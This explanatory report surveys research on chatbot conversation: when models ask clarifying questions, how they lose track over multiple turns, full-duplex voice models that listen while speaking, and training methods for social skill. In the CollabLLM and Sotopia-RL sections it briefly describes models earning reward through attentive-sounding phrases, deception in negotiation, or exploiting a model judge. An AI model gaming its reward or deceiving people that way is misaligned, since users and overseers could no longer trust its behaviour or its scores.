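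The same researchers built a test from users' opening messages. Each message calls for one of three responses: a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an answer. Random choice would score 33%, and the models averaged 23%. They almost always behaved correctly when no question was necessary, but asked an appropriate one in only 2% of the cases that called for it. The low score partly reflects how the researchers defined those cases. They used a program to predict which messages would lead to further questions or corrections from the user, and it selected some that many people would be happy to have answered directly, such as "What causes tailbone pain?"

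More recent models ask more often, at least when a gap is obvious. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), researchers removed what each question was about, and five models asked for clarification or declined to answer 34% of the time but answered anyway the rest of the time. Asking more isn't always better. In *LHAW* (2026), models working on long tasks could ask a simulated user questions. When GPT-5.2 asked something, it asked unnecessary questions in 38% of runs, while Gemini models asked too little in 31%.

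### When a request arrives in pieces

Users often reveal what they want gradually, and a chatbot that answers too early may have to undo its work. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one example, a simulated user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes.

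A person would probably ask what "ready" means. A model that starts calculating before it reaches the melting rate will get 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours. Once it has that rate, 8 snowballs an hour, it should start again with a net gain of 12 an hour, which gives 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours. If it adjusts its first answer instead, it may calculate that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that replacing them takes another 1.2 hours. That total of 4.2 hours is wrong because snowballs also melt during the extra time.

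Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the instructions arrived in pieces instead of all at once, even though on most tasks a correct answer at any point in the conversation counted as a success. The best attempts at a given task were only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled. Models guessed missing details, offered complete solutions too soon and then relied too much on them.

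These models date from 2025 or earlier. Two of the same researchers later tested newer models with a similar method in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026). The table compares the results for instructions that arrived in pieces but didn't otherwise change.

| Study | Model | Arithmetic, all at once | Arithmetic, in pieces | Database queries, all at once | Database queries, in pieces |
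|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 91.7% | 70.7% | 93.0% | 46.0% |
| Laban and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.2% | 64.3% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Tack and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 97.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Tack and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 99.0% | 96.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |

The original problem has mostly disappeared for these two kinds of task. Some of the difference comes from the method, since Tack and colleagues added information only twice, while Laban and colleagues split each instruction as finely as they could. The two studies also used different database questions. But in the earlier study GPT-4o became unreliable even when the information arrived in two messages, so the newer models have probably improved. GPT-5.5's score still fell from 65% to 46% on questions that required searching through documents.

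Models now have more trouble when the user changes the task. For example, a user might ask a model to find a restaurant and then to book a table there, which requires only some of the earlier details. After two such changes, GPT-5.5's arithmetic score fell from 99% to 87.5% and its database score from 80% to 65%. When the conversations also included added details and corrections, all nine models in the study lost between 16% and 23% of their arithmetic scores.

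Tack and colleagues also asked GPT-5.1 to state what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time when the user had added two details, but 82% of the time when the user had changed the task twice, so some of the errors came from losing track of the request. When the researchers restated the whole current request in each message, GPT-5.5 regained 10 of the 15 points it had lost on database queries.

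Two other studies suggest that later turns are still harder, though the causes vary. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 two questions later. This may be because patients' later questions are more difficult. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering. Some did worse as soon as the researchers reworded a question as conversational clues, while others found the right evidence but failed to use it over several turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its original score.

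### Why models guess

The simplest explanation for why a chatbot misreads what a user wants is that the user hasn't said enough. Many questions in standard tests are incomplete, and *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) reports that models answer more accurately after someone rewrites such questions in full. A chatbot also usually knows less about the user than a friend would, and in text it can't see when the user looks puzzled. This missing information explains why the model's first guess is wrong, but not why it doesn't ask the user what they mean.

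Missing information doesn't explain the errors at the end of the conversations that Laban and colleagues simulated, because by then the model had every piece of the instructions. When they put the same pieces in a single message, models kept 95.1% of their original scores. When they instead added a last message repeating all the pieces, GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 90.9% it scored when it received them together at the start. GPT-4o had the complete instructions in both cases, so the remaining gap of 14 points must be due to the earlier conversation, including its own premature answers.

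Difficulty recognising unclear requests is only part of the reason models rarely ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on the same questions in two ways. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, such as "Who was the president?", where the answer depends on the year. When simply asked the question, even the models most inclined to seek clarification did so only about 5% of the time. But many of the models called clear questions ambiguous too, so part of their apparent skill was response bias. The study used fairly old models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

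Training probably accounts for part of that difference. The raters whose preferences shape a chatbot usually judge one reply at a time, and a complete answer looks more helpful than a question, even if the question would have led to a better result later. In one widely used preference dataset, Shaikh and colleagues found questions in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. They trained a small open model on this dataset and tested it at ten stages. The longer the training continued, the less the model's choices about where to clarify, follow up or acknowledge matched people's choices.

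This is the best evidence on training because the researchers followed a single model and could see what changed. But it doesn't show that preference training is the whole cause. Before that stage, the model asked clarifying questions in only 0.5% of its messages, compared with 3% for people. Preference training raised this to 0.9%, but the model asked the questions in the wrong places.

Telling models to ask more questions has not fully solved the problem, which suggests that the cause is more than habit. When Shaikh and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 this instruction, follow-up questions rose from 11% of messages to 42%, above the human rate of 28%. The model's agreement with people about where to ask them rose from 0.12 to 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers call this improvement minimal, but it was substantial given that two people agreed at only 0.36. For clarifying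 questions, agreement stayed at about zero. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given newer methods of prompting either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore trained the models to judge when to ask and how to ask as separate skills.

Deciding when to ask seems to be the harder part for at least some models. In the 2025 study, Shaikh and colleagues had a separate program predict whether a user's message called for a question and, if so, what kind. A small Llama model given these predictions scored 54%, about twice the score of the best model without them. The program had an advantage because the researchers had used the same kind of program to choose the test messages.

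## How are chatbots made to listen, watch and speak at the same time?

A chatbot has to choose when to ask a question as well as what to ask. In text, the user signals the chatbot's turn by sending a message. Speech has no such clear signal, yet people usually take over from each other within a fraction of a second. Developers have tried to match this timing with a chain of separate models, then with a single speech model that waits for silence, and most recently with full-duplex models that keep listening while they speak.

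### Waiting for silence

The first ChatGPT Voice was a cascaded system, in which three models ran one after another. A speech recogniser transcribed the user's words, a language model wrote a reply, and a synthesiser read it aloud. This let people talk to the strongest text models of the time, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* help page still lists a version of it as an option. But each model depends on the output of the one before it, so the delays add up. The language model also receives only a transcript, which leaves out the speaker's tone.

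ChatGPT's next voice system, Advanced Voice Mode, used one model that took in and produced sound directly. This kept more of what the transcript had left out and shortened the delay. But the model still ran only once per turn, so a smaller program, the turn detector, had to determine when the user had finished. Turn detectors commonly rely on voice-activity detection, which classifies each moment of sound as speech or not. After enough silence, the detector treats the turn as over and starts the large model.

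It is hard to choose how much silence the detector should wait for before deciding that someone has finished speaking. If it waits half a second, the chatbot interrupts the six-second pause in the wedding speech. If it waits seven seconds, the woman can finish, but the chatbot also takes seven seconds to start answering every simple question. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes the same dilemma at OpenAI. An early guess cuts the user off, a late one makes the chatbot feel slow, and the large model can't start work until the detector has guessed.

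A human listener would use the words as well as the silence, and could easily tell that someone who stops after "what time is it?" has finished but someone who stops after "and my father always" hasn't. A detector that only separates speech from silence can't tell the difference, and the model that could isn't running yet.

A turn-based model takes in nothing new while it replies, so developers imitate interruption by having the detector stop the reply when it picks up the user's voice. But listeners also make short sounds such as "mhm", called backchannels, to show they are following without taking the turn. A detector that reacts to any speech will stop the chatbot at every backchannel.

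Finally, the detector responds only to sound. If the woman begins to cry silently in front of the camera, nothing starts the model, even if the software is recording every frame.

### Cutting a conversation into slices

A full-duplex model needs no separate turn detector because the model itself continuously determines whether to speak. Alexandre Défossez and colleagues introduced Moshi, an early full-duplex speech model, in 2024. It treats a dialogue as parallel streams of sound instead of alternating messages (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026, *DIVE*). The user's stream continues while Moshi talks, so pauses and overlaps are part of the input.

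Moshi was weak at answering factual questions. *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (Ji, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reproduces figures showing that it answered 26.3% of one set of spoken questions correctly, compared with 45.2% for Qwen2-Audio, a turn-based model of the same size. The two models differ in training as well as design, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of continuous listening.

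Thinking Machines Lab extended the approach to video in May 2026 with TML-Interaction-Small. The system divides time into slices of 200 milliseconds, which the lab calls micro-turns. For each slice, the model takes in the sound and images that have just arrived, as tokens, and then generates 200 milliseconds of output, which may be silence. Input and output alternate in a single sequence:

input₁, output₁, input₂, output₂, input₃, output₃, …

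The model switches between reading and writing five times a second while the microphone and loudspeaker both keep running, so to the user it seems to listen and speak at almost the same time. Silence also takes up slices, 30 of them for the six-second pause in the wedding speech, which gives the model a record of elapsed time.

Suppose a user says "Count my push-ups" and does four in front of the camera. Ten seconds make 50 slices, and a model that counted perfectly might use them like this:

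| Slices | Time | Camera and microphone | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0–1.6 s | The spoken request | Silence |
| 9–11 | 1.6–2.2 s | The user gets into position | "Sure" |
| 12–19 | 2.2–3.8 s | The first push-up | Silence |
| 20–21 | 3.8–4.2 s | The arms straighten, and the second push-up begins | "One" |
| 22–28 | 4.2–5.6 s | The second push-up | Silence |
| 29–30 | 5.6–6.0 s | The arms straighten, and the third push-up begins | "Two" |
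| 31–50 | 6.0–10.0 s | The third and fourth push-ups, then rest | "Three" in slices 38–39, "Four" in 47–48, otherwise silence |

In each of the 50 slices, the model chooses whether to speak, and it produces speech in 11 and silence in the other 39. It also keeps receiving images while it says "one", so it doesn't miss the start of the next push-up.

When a user asks a turn-based system to count push-ups, the detector registers the end of the sentence and the model says "Sure". The detector then waits for more speech, but push-ups are almost silent, so it never starts the model again. Thinking Machines Lab uses this example to explain why such systems stay quiet. The cause is the wait for speech, not poor vision. If the user asked "How many was that?" at the end, the model would run again, and it might get the total right if the software had kept the video frames.

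A developer could get round this by running the model on a timer, perhaps once a second, and instructing it to speak only if something has changed. This divides the conversation into coarse time slices. The remaining differences are how quickly the system reacts and whether the model has learned in training when to keep quiet.

### What the slices achieve

Thinking Machines Lab compared its model with several turn-based ones, including OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 set to minimal reasoning. The table combines the lab's results with the scores that *Native Interaction Models* (2026) lists for the four tests of speaking unprompted.

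| Test | What the system has to do | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-Realtime-2 (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn latency | Reply soon after the user finishes | 0.40 s | 1.18 s |
| FD-bench v1.5 | Handle interruptions, backchannels, background speech and remarks to other people | 77.8 | 46.8 |
| TimeSpeak | Speak at times the user has set, such as every four seconds | 64.7% | 4.3% |
| CueSpeak | Speak at a cue, while the user is still talking | 81.7% | 2.9% |
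| RepCount-A | Count repeated actions on video | 35.4% | 1.3% |
| ProactiveVideoQA | Answer when the video reveals the answer | 33.5 | 25.0 |
| QIVD | Answer a spoken question about a video | 54.0% | 57.5% |

The lead over other systems is smaller than the latency comparison suggests. In the same tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live took 0.57 seconds and OpenAI's older GPT-Realtime-1.5 took 0.59, so the lead over the fastest rival was 0.17 seconds.

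CueSpeak is the lab's own test, written so that a system can get full marks only by talking at the same time as the user, as a full-duplex model can. In one example, the user asks the system to supply the right word whenever they slip into another language. A system that waits for the user to stop will fail almost regardless of how well it understands the request. GPT-Realtime-2's score of 2.9% confirms that it can't speak at such moments, but the newer model's 81.7% doesn't show how well it would do on cues that somebody else had chosen.

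The counting result is weaker than the gap suggests. A final count passed if it was within one of the true number, so "three", "four" and "five" would all have passed for four push-ups. Even so, TML-Interaction-Small failed on nearly two-thirds of the videos. Slicing makes the counting shown in the push-up table possible, but this model does not do it reliably.

A system that never speaks scores 25.0 out of 100 on ProactiveVideoQA, and GPT-Realtime-2 scored the same. TML-Interaction-Small scored 33.5. When people in the videos asked their questions aloud, so that a turn-based system would run at the right moment, TML-Interaction-Small did slightly worse than GPT-Realtime-2. Continuous watching helps a model look at the right time, but it doesn't fix the weaknesses of current vision models.

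An outside test suggests that turn-based systems do not always stay silent. In October 2026, Chen, Liu and Liu tested live models on 525 cases in six kinds of task. They did not include TML-Interaction-Small or GPT-Live, OpenAI's full-duplex voice model. In one task, models had to count each repetition as it happened. GPT-Realtime-2.1, a slightly later version of the model in the table, spoke within the right period for 59.9% of the repetitions. However, only 34.4% of its assessed counting replies gave the right number.

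Chen and colleagues don't explain what caused the model to speak when nobody was talking to it. It may have been called on a timer, or the newer version may behave differently. They measured how often models spoke in the right period, how quickly they did so and whether the replies were correct, but none of their published scores penalizes a model for speaking when it should have kept quiet. This favors talkative models, because one that called out numbers continuously would often be on time by accident.

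The test shows that quick replies don't guarantee good timing. GPT-Realtime-2.1 replied in 0.83 seconds on average but was on time in only 53.8% of cases across the six tasks, the best result in the test. On spoken accounts that gradually reveal a danger, it was on time in just 20% of cases.

A full-duplex design doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. In another task, the user corrects a fact or adds a condition while the chatbot is talking, which should suit a model that keeps listening as it speaks. GPT-Realtime-2.1 gave an acceptable reply 37.8% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live 33.2%. DuplexOmni, an open full-duplex model, did so only 7.3% of the time. It was weak on every task, so it probably has more trouble understanding what people say than hearing it in time.

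### Is slicing an old idea?

Fine slicing predates Thinking Machines Lab. Goedecke, in *Thinking Machines and interaction models*, points out that Moshi and other full-duplex speech models were already switching rapidly between listening and speaking. Some of the lab's most striking demonstrations, such as live translation, need only that ability. The lab cites these full-duplex models as predecessors that work without a turn detector.

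Goedecke thinks the scale and the video input are new. TML-Interaction-Small has 276 billion adjustable values, about 40 times as many as Moshi, although it uses only 12 billion of them at a time. Moshi's original design could not have counted push-ups, because it took in only sound.

The lab compared its model with commercial turn-based systems, not with Moshi or its successors. The large leads on TimeSpeak and CueSpeak therefore show the benefit of letting a model speak at any moment, but they don't show whether a bigger full-duplex model does this better than a small one.

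### Handing over the hard questions

A model that has to produce output every 200 milliseconds can't stop to reason for a minute. It also has to be small enough to run at that speed. Thinking Machines Lab reports that its larger models are too slow to run this way. Goedecke concludes that a model quick enough for live conversation can't be particularly intelligent by itself.

The usual remedy is for the live model to send a difficult request to a slower, more capable model, keep the conversation going, and work the answer in when it arrives. In the lab's system, the background model receives the whole conversation. It returns its answer in parts, and the live model is supposed to wait for a suitable moment to mention them. On BigBench Audio, a test of reasoning about spoken questions, TML-Interaction-Small scored 75.7% alone and 96.5% with the background model. GPT-Realtime-2 scored 96.6%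 at a high reasoning setting.

Delegation introduces new errors. The live model has to detect when a question is too hard for it, which is difficult for a weak model. Goedecke also wonders whether the live model will often have to correct something it said while waiting for the better answer.

OpenAI adopted the same division in GPT-Live, which replaced Advanced Voice Mode as the standard ChatGPT voice in July 2026. GPT-Live takes in sound continuously and chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. At launch it passed searches and harder reasoning to GPT-5.5. To save time, OpenAI's servers give the larger model the conversation's context before it receives a request. They also handle speech separately from these requests, so a slow search doesn't make the voice stutter.

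Other parts of ChatGPT still need the conversation split into turns, including the chat window, which displays separate messages, and some of the safety software. A server therefore reconstructs turns from partial transcripts and timing. The text can change until one speaker has held the floor for long enough. According to Uberti and Malkani, a brief "mm hmm" from the chatbot doesn't need to be a separate message, but a substantial interjection often should be.

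Most of the published evidence for GPT-Live comes from OpenAI and its customers. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports a gain of 30 percentage points over GPT-Realtime-2.1 on tests of full-duplex behaviour. Speak, which makes a language tutor, found that GPT-Live interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems. Language tutoring is a good use for GPT-Live because learners often pause to search for words.

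OpenAI's help page is more cautious than its announcements. It advises users who want to think aloud to ask the chatbot to wait, but warns that long pauses or background speech may still make it respond. The woman with the wedding speech could ask it to wait and still be interrupted during her six-second pause. The page also says that GPT-Live is meant mainly for conversations with one person and may reply when people are talking to each other.

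GPT-Live launched without live video or screen sharing, and its updated version, GPT-Live-1.1, still lacks both, according to the same help page. The page directs users who want these features to the older Advanced mode. ChatGPT users must therefore choose between a voice that listens continuously and one that can see through the camera.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live takes in both sound and video. But Thinking Machines Lab, which tested Google's service among others, wrote in May that the commercial live services of the time used only sound to determine when to speak. ByteDance's SeedRealtime, which appeared in August, combines continuous sound and video in a full-duplex model. According to Ji and colleagues, it can respond to a change in the scene without a spoken request.

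### An open model and its training

The companies reveal little about how they teach a model when to speak. Ji and colleagues, most of them at Tencent and Chinese universities, released the model, code and data for their system, Gander, in September 2026. Gander has about 9 billion parameters and builds on an earlier open model, MiniCPM-o 4.5.

Gander works in one-second slices, five times as long as those of TML-Interaction-Small. In each slice it takes in the new sound and images, then outputs one of three control tokens. "Listen" keeps it silent, "speak" lets it generate words, and "interrupt" stops a reply it has already begun, for example because the user has started talking. Ji and colleagues found that separating the decision to speak from the generation of words made the model's behaviour more stable. But because the model decides only once a second, even a correct decision may come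 noticeably late.

Ordinary chatbot data can't teach a chatbot to listen and speak at the same time, because written conversations contain no overlapping speech. Ji and colleagues therefore generated about 261,000 spoken dialogues with explicit timing. When a user interrupts in one of these dialogues, the data include the words the chatbot would have said next, which the user never hears. The researchers then removed dialogues in which the user responds to something in that unheard part.

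The researchers also distinguish interruptions from backchannels in the dialogues. A remark counts as a backchannel only if it falls inside the other speaker's turn and is very short, under six words in English. If it contains a question, request or objection, they treat it as an ordinary turn. The chatbot should therefore keep talking after "Right, I see" but stop for "Right, but which one?" To avoid repetition, the researchers drew the backchannels from a list of 170 English and 266 Chinese expressions.

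The researchers also trained Gander to hold back by including irrelevant videos, background noise and conversations between other people, which make up about 8.5% of the full training set. The user's speech in the generated dialogues is synthetic, and the researchers left out markers for sounds such as laughs and sighs because they made the synthesiser unreliable. As a result, Gander was trained on fewer examples of a user's voice breaking than of a user saying "uh-huh".

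Ji and colleagues tested Gander on 100 spoken service requests that included natural hesitations, and compared its results with those published for other systems. The table converts the percentages into numbers of requests.

| System | Replied | Replied too early | Replied without interrupting | Completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gander | 100 | 8 | 92 | 40 |
| GPT-Realtime | 96 | 13 | 83 | 60 |
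| Recogniser, GPT-4o and synthesiser | 100 | 33 | 67 | 45 |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 78 | 15 | 63 | 54 |

Interruption counts alone are misleading because a system can avoid interrupting by waiting too long. Gemini interrupted 15 times but failed to reply to 22 requests. The cascaded system always replied, but a third of the time it started before the user had finished. Gander had the best timing, though its lead over GPT-Realtime on 100 requests may partly be due to chance.

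Gander had good timing but completed the fewest tasks of the four systems. It also began about half its replies with a filler phrase, compared with a sixth for GPT-Realtime. Its background model, a coding agent running on GPT-5.6, completed 52 tasks when given a written transcript of the request directly. The full system completed 12 fewer, so the loss occurred somewhere between hearing the user and speaking the answer. Ji and colleagues suggest two causes but did not separate them. The live model may delegate badly, and the test relies on a transcript of the synthetic voice, which can contain errors.

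Gander also lost some of the ability of its predecessor, MiniCPM-o 4.5, to understand video with sound. Scores fell from 55.7% to 49.6% on one test and from 80.2% to 78.5% on another. The first test depends more on fine details, such as counting objects.

Gander's way of delegating brings back a weakness of the oldest design, because the background model that does the reasoning receives only a transcript of the user's words and the last relevant video frames. If the woman's voice shakes as she asks for help with her speech, only the live model receives that sound. It could describe her tone in its request, but it would first have to recognise that the tone mattered.

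### What continuous listening costs

A full-duplex model has to keep working when nobody is talking. In the push-up example, it produces silence in 39 of 50 slices but has to process the input in all 50. Uberti and Malkani found that this led OpenAI to measure capacity less by how many requests a processor could handle than by how many conversations the whole system could sustain while delivering every piece of sound on time. In September 2026, OpenAI charged developers $0.05 a minute ($3 an hour) for GPT-Live, not including the cost of the background model.

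Network delay is also harder to hide. A turn-based system can tolerate a recording that arrives slightly late, but in a live stream the delay may become an audible gap. OpenAI's software covers short gaps by stretching the sound slightly, then playing it faster to catch up. Distance adds to the delay, so the company had to consider its servers' location as well as their speed.

Even starting a call took time, because the standard method needed six exchanges between the user's device and the server before sound could flow. OpenAI reduced this to one, which saves half a second if each exchange takes a tenth of a second. Better software can't fix a poor connection, however, and Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that its system gets significantly worse on one.

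The most persistent problem is memory, because tokens build up even when nothing happens. GPT-Live eventually has to shorten its record of the conversation to stay within the model's limit. Doing this in the running model would interrupt the call, because the model would have to process the shortened record from the beginning. So OpenAI has a second copy of the model process the shorter record while the first keeps talking, and switches to the second copy once it has caught up with the conversation.

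Gander uses a simpler method, discarding everything older than 128 seconds. By the end of a five-minute wedding speech, it would have lost nearly three minutes from the start, so it couldn't tell the woman whether her closing line worked as an answer to her opening joke.

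## How are models trained to deal with people better?

A chatbot with perfect timing can still misjudge the person it is talking to. Ordinary training helps only a little, because captions seldom mention how the people in a picture are getting on, and raters usually compare single replies rather than whole conversations. Some researchers have therefore trained models on people's judgements of social scenes, on gaze and gesture, or on how whole conversations turn out. Others leave the model unchanged and give it a written record of what each person knows.

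### Learning which scenes people find alike

For *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2026) collected 49,484 choices from 245 people about 250 three-second clips of two people interacting. On each trial, a participant watched three clips and chose the odd one out, based on what the people were doing. Each choice implies that the other two clips are more alike. For example, someone shown friends sparring for fun, friends dancing and strangers fighting might pick the fight, although the sparring involves much the same movements.

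They used the choices to adjust video encoders. The distance d between two clips is 1 minus the dot product of their vectors, scaled to length 1. If people found clips i and j alike and picked k as the odd one out, the loss is

L = max(0, d(i,j) − d(i,k) + 0.2)

Suppose the sparring is 0.5 from the dancing and 0.4 from the fight. The loss is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.3, so training moves the sparring closer to the dancing and away from the fight. The loss reaches zero once the fight is at least 0.2 further from the sparring than the dancing is. A second loss compares the distances between clips in a batch of 24 with how often people judged each pair alike. This shapes how the whole collection is arranged. Training changed less than 2% of each encoder's adjustable values.

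Garcia and Isik measured the gain on 50 clips that had not appeared in training. They correlated the model's distances with people's judgements and squared the correlation to get the share of variation in the judgements that the model accounts for.

| Source of the distances | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1, a video encoder, before training | 0.058 |
| The same encoder, trained to imitate a text model's view of the captions | 0.123 |
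| The best text model, working from captions alone | 0.134 |
| The same encoder, trained on people's choices | 0.165 |
| Ceiling | 0.213 |

The ceiling reflects how well the choices of half the participants predict those of the other half, and it is low because people disagree. The trained encoder reached 78% of it. Training on captions helped less, so the choices evidently contain something that one-sentence captions leave out. That extra part is small, however, as the share that only the video model could account for rose from 0.02 to 0.04.

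The main weakness is that all the judgements came from people recruited through an American university's research pool, whose average age was 19.5. Pooling their choices also treats disagreement as noise, although two people may reasonably see the same scene differently. Garcia and Isik also trained encoders, not chatbots. The counting experiment in *ResVision* showed that a language model can fail to use information that its visual tokens contain, so a better encoder might not change what a chatbot says.

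### Looking at the right person

In a group, a model also has to work out who is looking or pointing at whom. *GRASP* (Kim, Cao and colleagues, 2026) built 290,000 training questions about this from 749 hours of video, including television dialogue and party games that involve bluffing. Software tracked each person and estimated where they were looking. Google's Gemini then labelled gestures such as pointing and wrote the questions. The video given to the model being trained has a numbered box around each person, so the model can refer to them as P0, P1 and so on.

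A model can reach the right answer by guessing, so Kim and colleagues also reward it for naming the right people in its reasoning. Precision P is the share of the people it names who were involved in the event, and recall R is the share of those involved whom it names:

r = P × (1 + R)

Suppose P0 and P2 exchange a glance in a room of four. Naming just those two earns 1 × 2 = 2. Naming only P0 earns 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, and naming all four earns 0.5 × 2 = 1, so listing everyone is a poor strategy. This part has a weight of 0.2 in the total reward, compared with 1 for a correct answer.

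Training raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's score on GRASP's own test from 38.3% to 50.4%, about the same as the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50.5%. When training rewarded only correct answers in the right format, the score reached 41.1%.

The reward depends on who took part, but not on what they did or when. A model could name P0 and P2, wrongly claim that P2 looked away, and still get the reward. Some of the gain may also come from learning patterns specific to the labelling software, because software produced the labels and the test questions were made by the same process as the training questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead on gestures is uncertain for a similar reason, since a Gemini model labelled them.

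*Multi-speaker Attention Alignment for Multimodal Social Interaction* (Ouyang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the simpler problem of connecting each speaker's words to the right person in the picture. A transcript may call someone "speaker 2", which does little to help the model find their face. In one Qwen model, the average attention from a speaker's label to that person's part of the picture was about a fifth of the attention from an object's name to the object.

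The researchers raised the attention scores between a speaker's words and that speaker's region of the picture, but only in parts of the network that already attended to people. The increase is larger for words that already attended more strongly to anyone in the picture, so a name gets a larger increase than a filler such as "yeah".

They tested this on videos of party games, with tasks such as identifying whom a player is addressing. Across three tasks, each with and without the later part of the conversation, Qwen averaged 64.6% from the transcript alone and only 65.0% with video and the speakers' positions. The attention change, which helps the model connect the words to the right people, raised this to 67.8%, a modest gain. The method also needs someone to supply each speaker's position, so a phone at a family dinner would first have to work out who was talking.

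### Rewarding what happens later

To encourage models to find out what users want, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a goal g that the chatbot isn't told. From each candidate reply m, the two models continue the conversation for a few turns. The reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

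MR(m) = E[ R\*(conversation up to m + continuation | g) ]

R\* = success − length cost + judge's rating

The success score measures how close the final document or answer is to a reference version. The length penalty rises with the number of tokens, up to a maximum of 1. The judge is another language model that rates how engaging the conversation was on a scale from 0 to 1.

In a hypothetical example, a woman asks a chatbot to fix the part of her wedding speech about her father. She wants to get through it without crying and keep her favourite story. The chatbot can cut the passage by half or ask what is wrong with it.

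| Conversation | Success | Length cost | Judge's rating | R\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the passage, scored at once | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Asks what is wrong, scored at once | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Cuts the passage, then simplifies what is left | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Asks what is wrong, then rewrites with the story intact | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

If scoring stops after one reply, the cut scores higher because a question produces no new passage. When scoring includes the next turn, the question scores much higher than the cut, so training makes the model more likely to ask.

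Wu and colleagues describe a test conversation in which the simulated user wanted a program to split a text file into words. The original model assumed that the user also wanted to remove punctuation and common words, and its program was wrong. The trained model asked about such choices first, and its final program passed every test. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the original model's reply higher, but the trained model's question scored much higher on the reward that took the next two or three turns into account.

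A simulated user makes this training practical, but the model may learn habits that don't suit real people. A simulated user can answer a third question with no drawback except the length penalty, while a person may give up. A model acting as judge may also reward phrases that sound attentive whether or not they help. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on document writing, its similarity score against the reference documents rose from 32.2 to 36.8, while its interactivity, as rated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doubled from 46 to 92. The trained model clearly seemed more collaborative, but its documents improved much less.

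Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, provide a more direct check. They trained a model on role-played tasks such as negotiation and persuasion, in which each character has a private goal. GPT-4o scores how well the character achieved its goal, G, out of 10. It then rereads the whole conversation τ and gives each utterance aₜ a share of the credit, A, between 0 and 1:

rₜ = G × A(aₜ, τ)

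An utterance with full credit earns a reward of 9 in a conversation that scored 9, but only 3 in one that scored 3. GPT-4o also assigns credit for maintaining the relationship and for gaining knowledge, and the final reward averages all three after rescaling. The trained model scored 7.81 when utterances were credited after the conversation had ended. When the credit was based on the earlier turns alone, it scored 6.69, no better than a model that had only imitated GPT-4o (6.76).

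The formula rewards whatever helped, so a misleading claim that wins a negotiation can also earn credit. The more general risk also appears when people rate the trained models.

| Training | GPT-4o's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier method, Sotopia-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reward for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Reward for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Yu and colleagues argue that the model learned real social skill instead of exploiting its judge, because the gains held with five partner models, five judge models and human raters. People preferred the final model to the one trained by the earlier method, but by only half the margin in GPT-4o's scores. Adding relationship and knowledge to the reward raised GPT-4o's score by 0.60 and people's by only 0.09, so most of that improvement didn't appear in the human ratings. Agreement among judge models doesn't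 rule out exploitation, because they may share the same biases.

### Keeping a record of who knows what

A chatbot can also keep explicit notes on the people it deals with. In the method of Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Models*, a language model turns a story into a step-by-step record of the situation and of what each person observes, does and thinks. A second model then answers questions using both the story and the record. For the story in which Lena moves Omar's keys, part of the record might look like this:

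| Event | Keys | What Omar observes | What Omar believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar puts the keys in a drawer and leaves | Drawer | The keys going into the drawer | They are in the drawer |
| Lena moves them | Coat pocket | Nothing | They are in the drawer |
| Omar comes back | Coat pocket | The room | They are in the drawer |

The model can now look up Omar's belief instead of working it out while answering. Adding a record improved the results in 30 of 35 comparisons across five tests. The largest average gain was on *FANToM*, a test in which people leave and rejoin a group conversation. There, the share of conversations for which a model answered every question correctly rose from 39% to 50%. A plain bulleted list worked about as well as a computer format, so the benefit came from writing the information down.

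The method depends on an accurate record. When Zhou and colleagues examined 64 wrong answers by OpenAI's o1, they traced 80% to errors in the record. If the second row wrongly listed Omar as seeing the move, even perfect reasoning would lead to the coat pocket. For some tests, the researchers also had to give the model artificial assumptions, such as that people know where everything is when they enter a room. In a real conversation, a chatbot would have to fill in the record from what it saw and heard.

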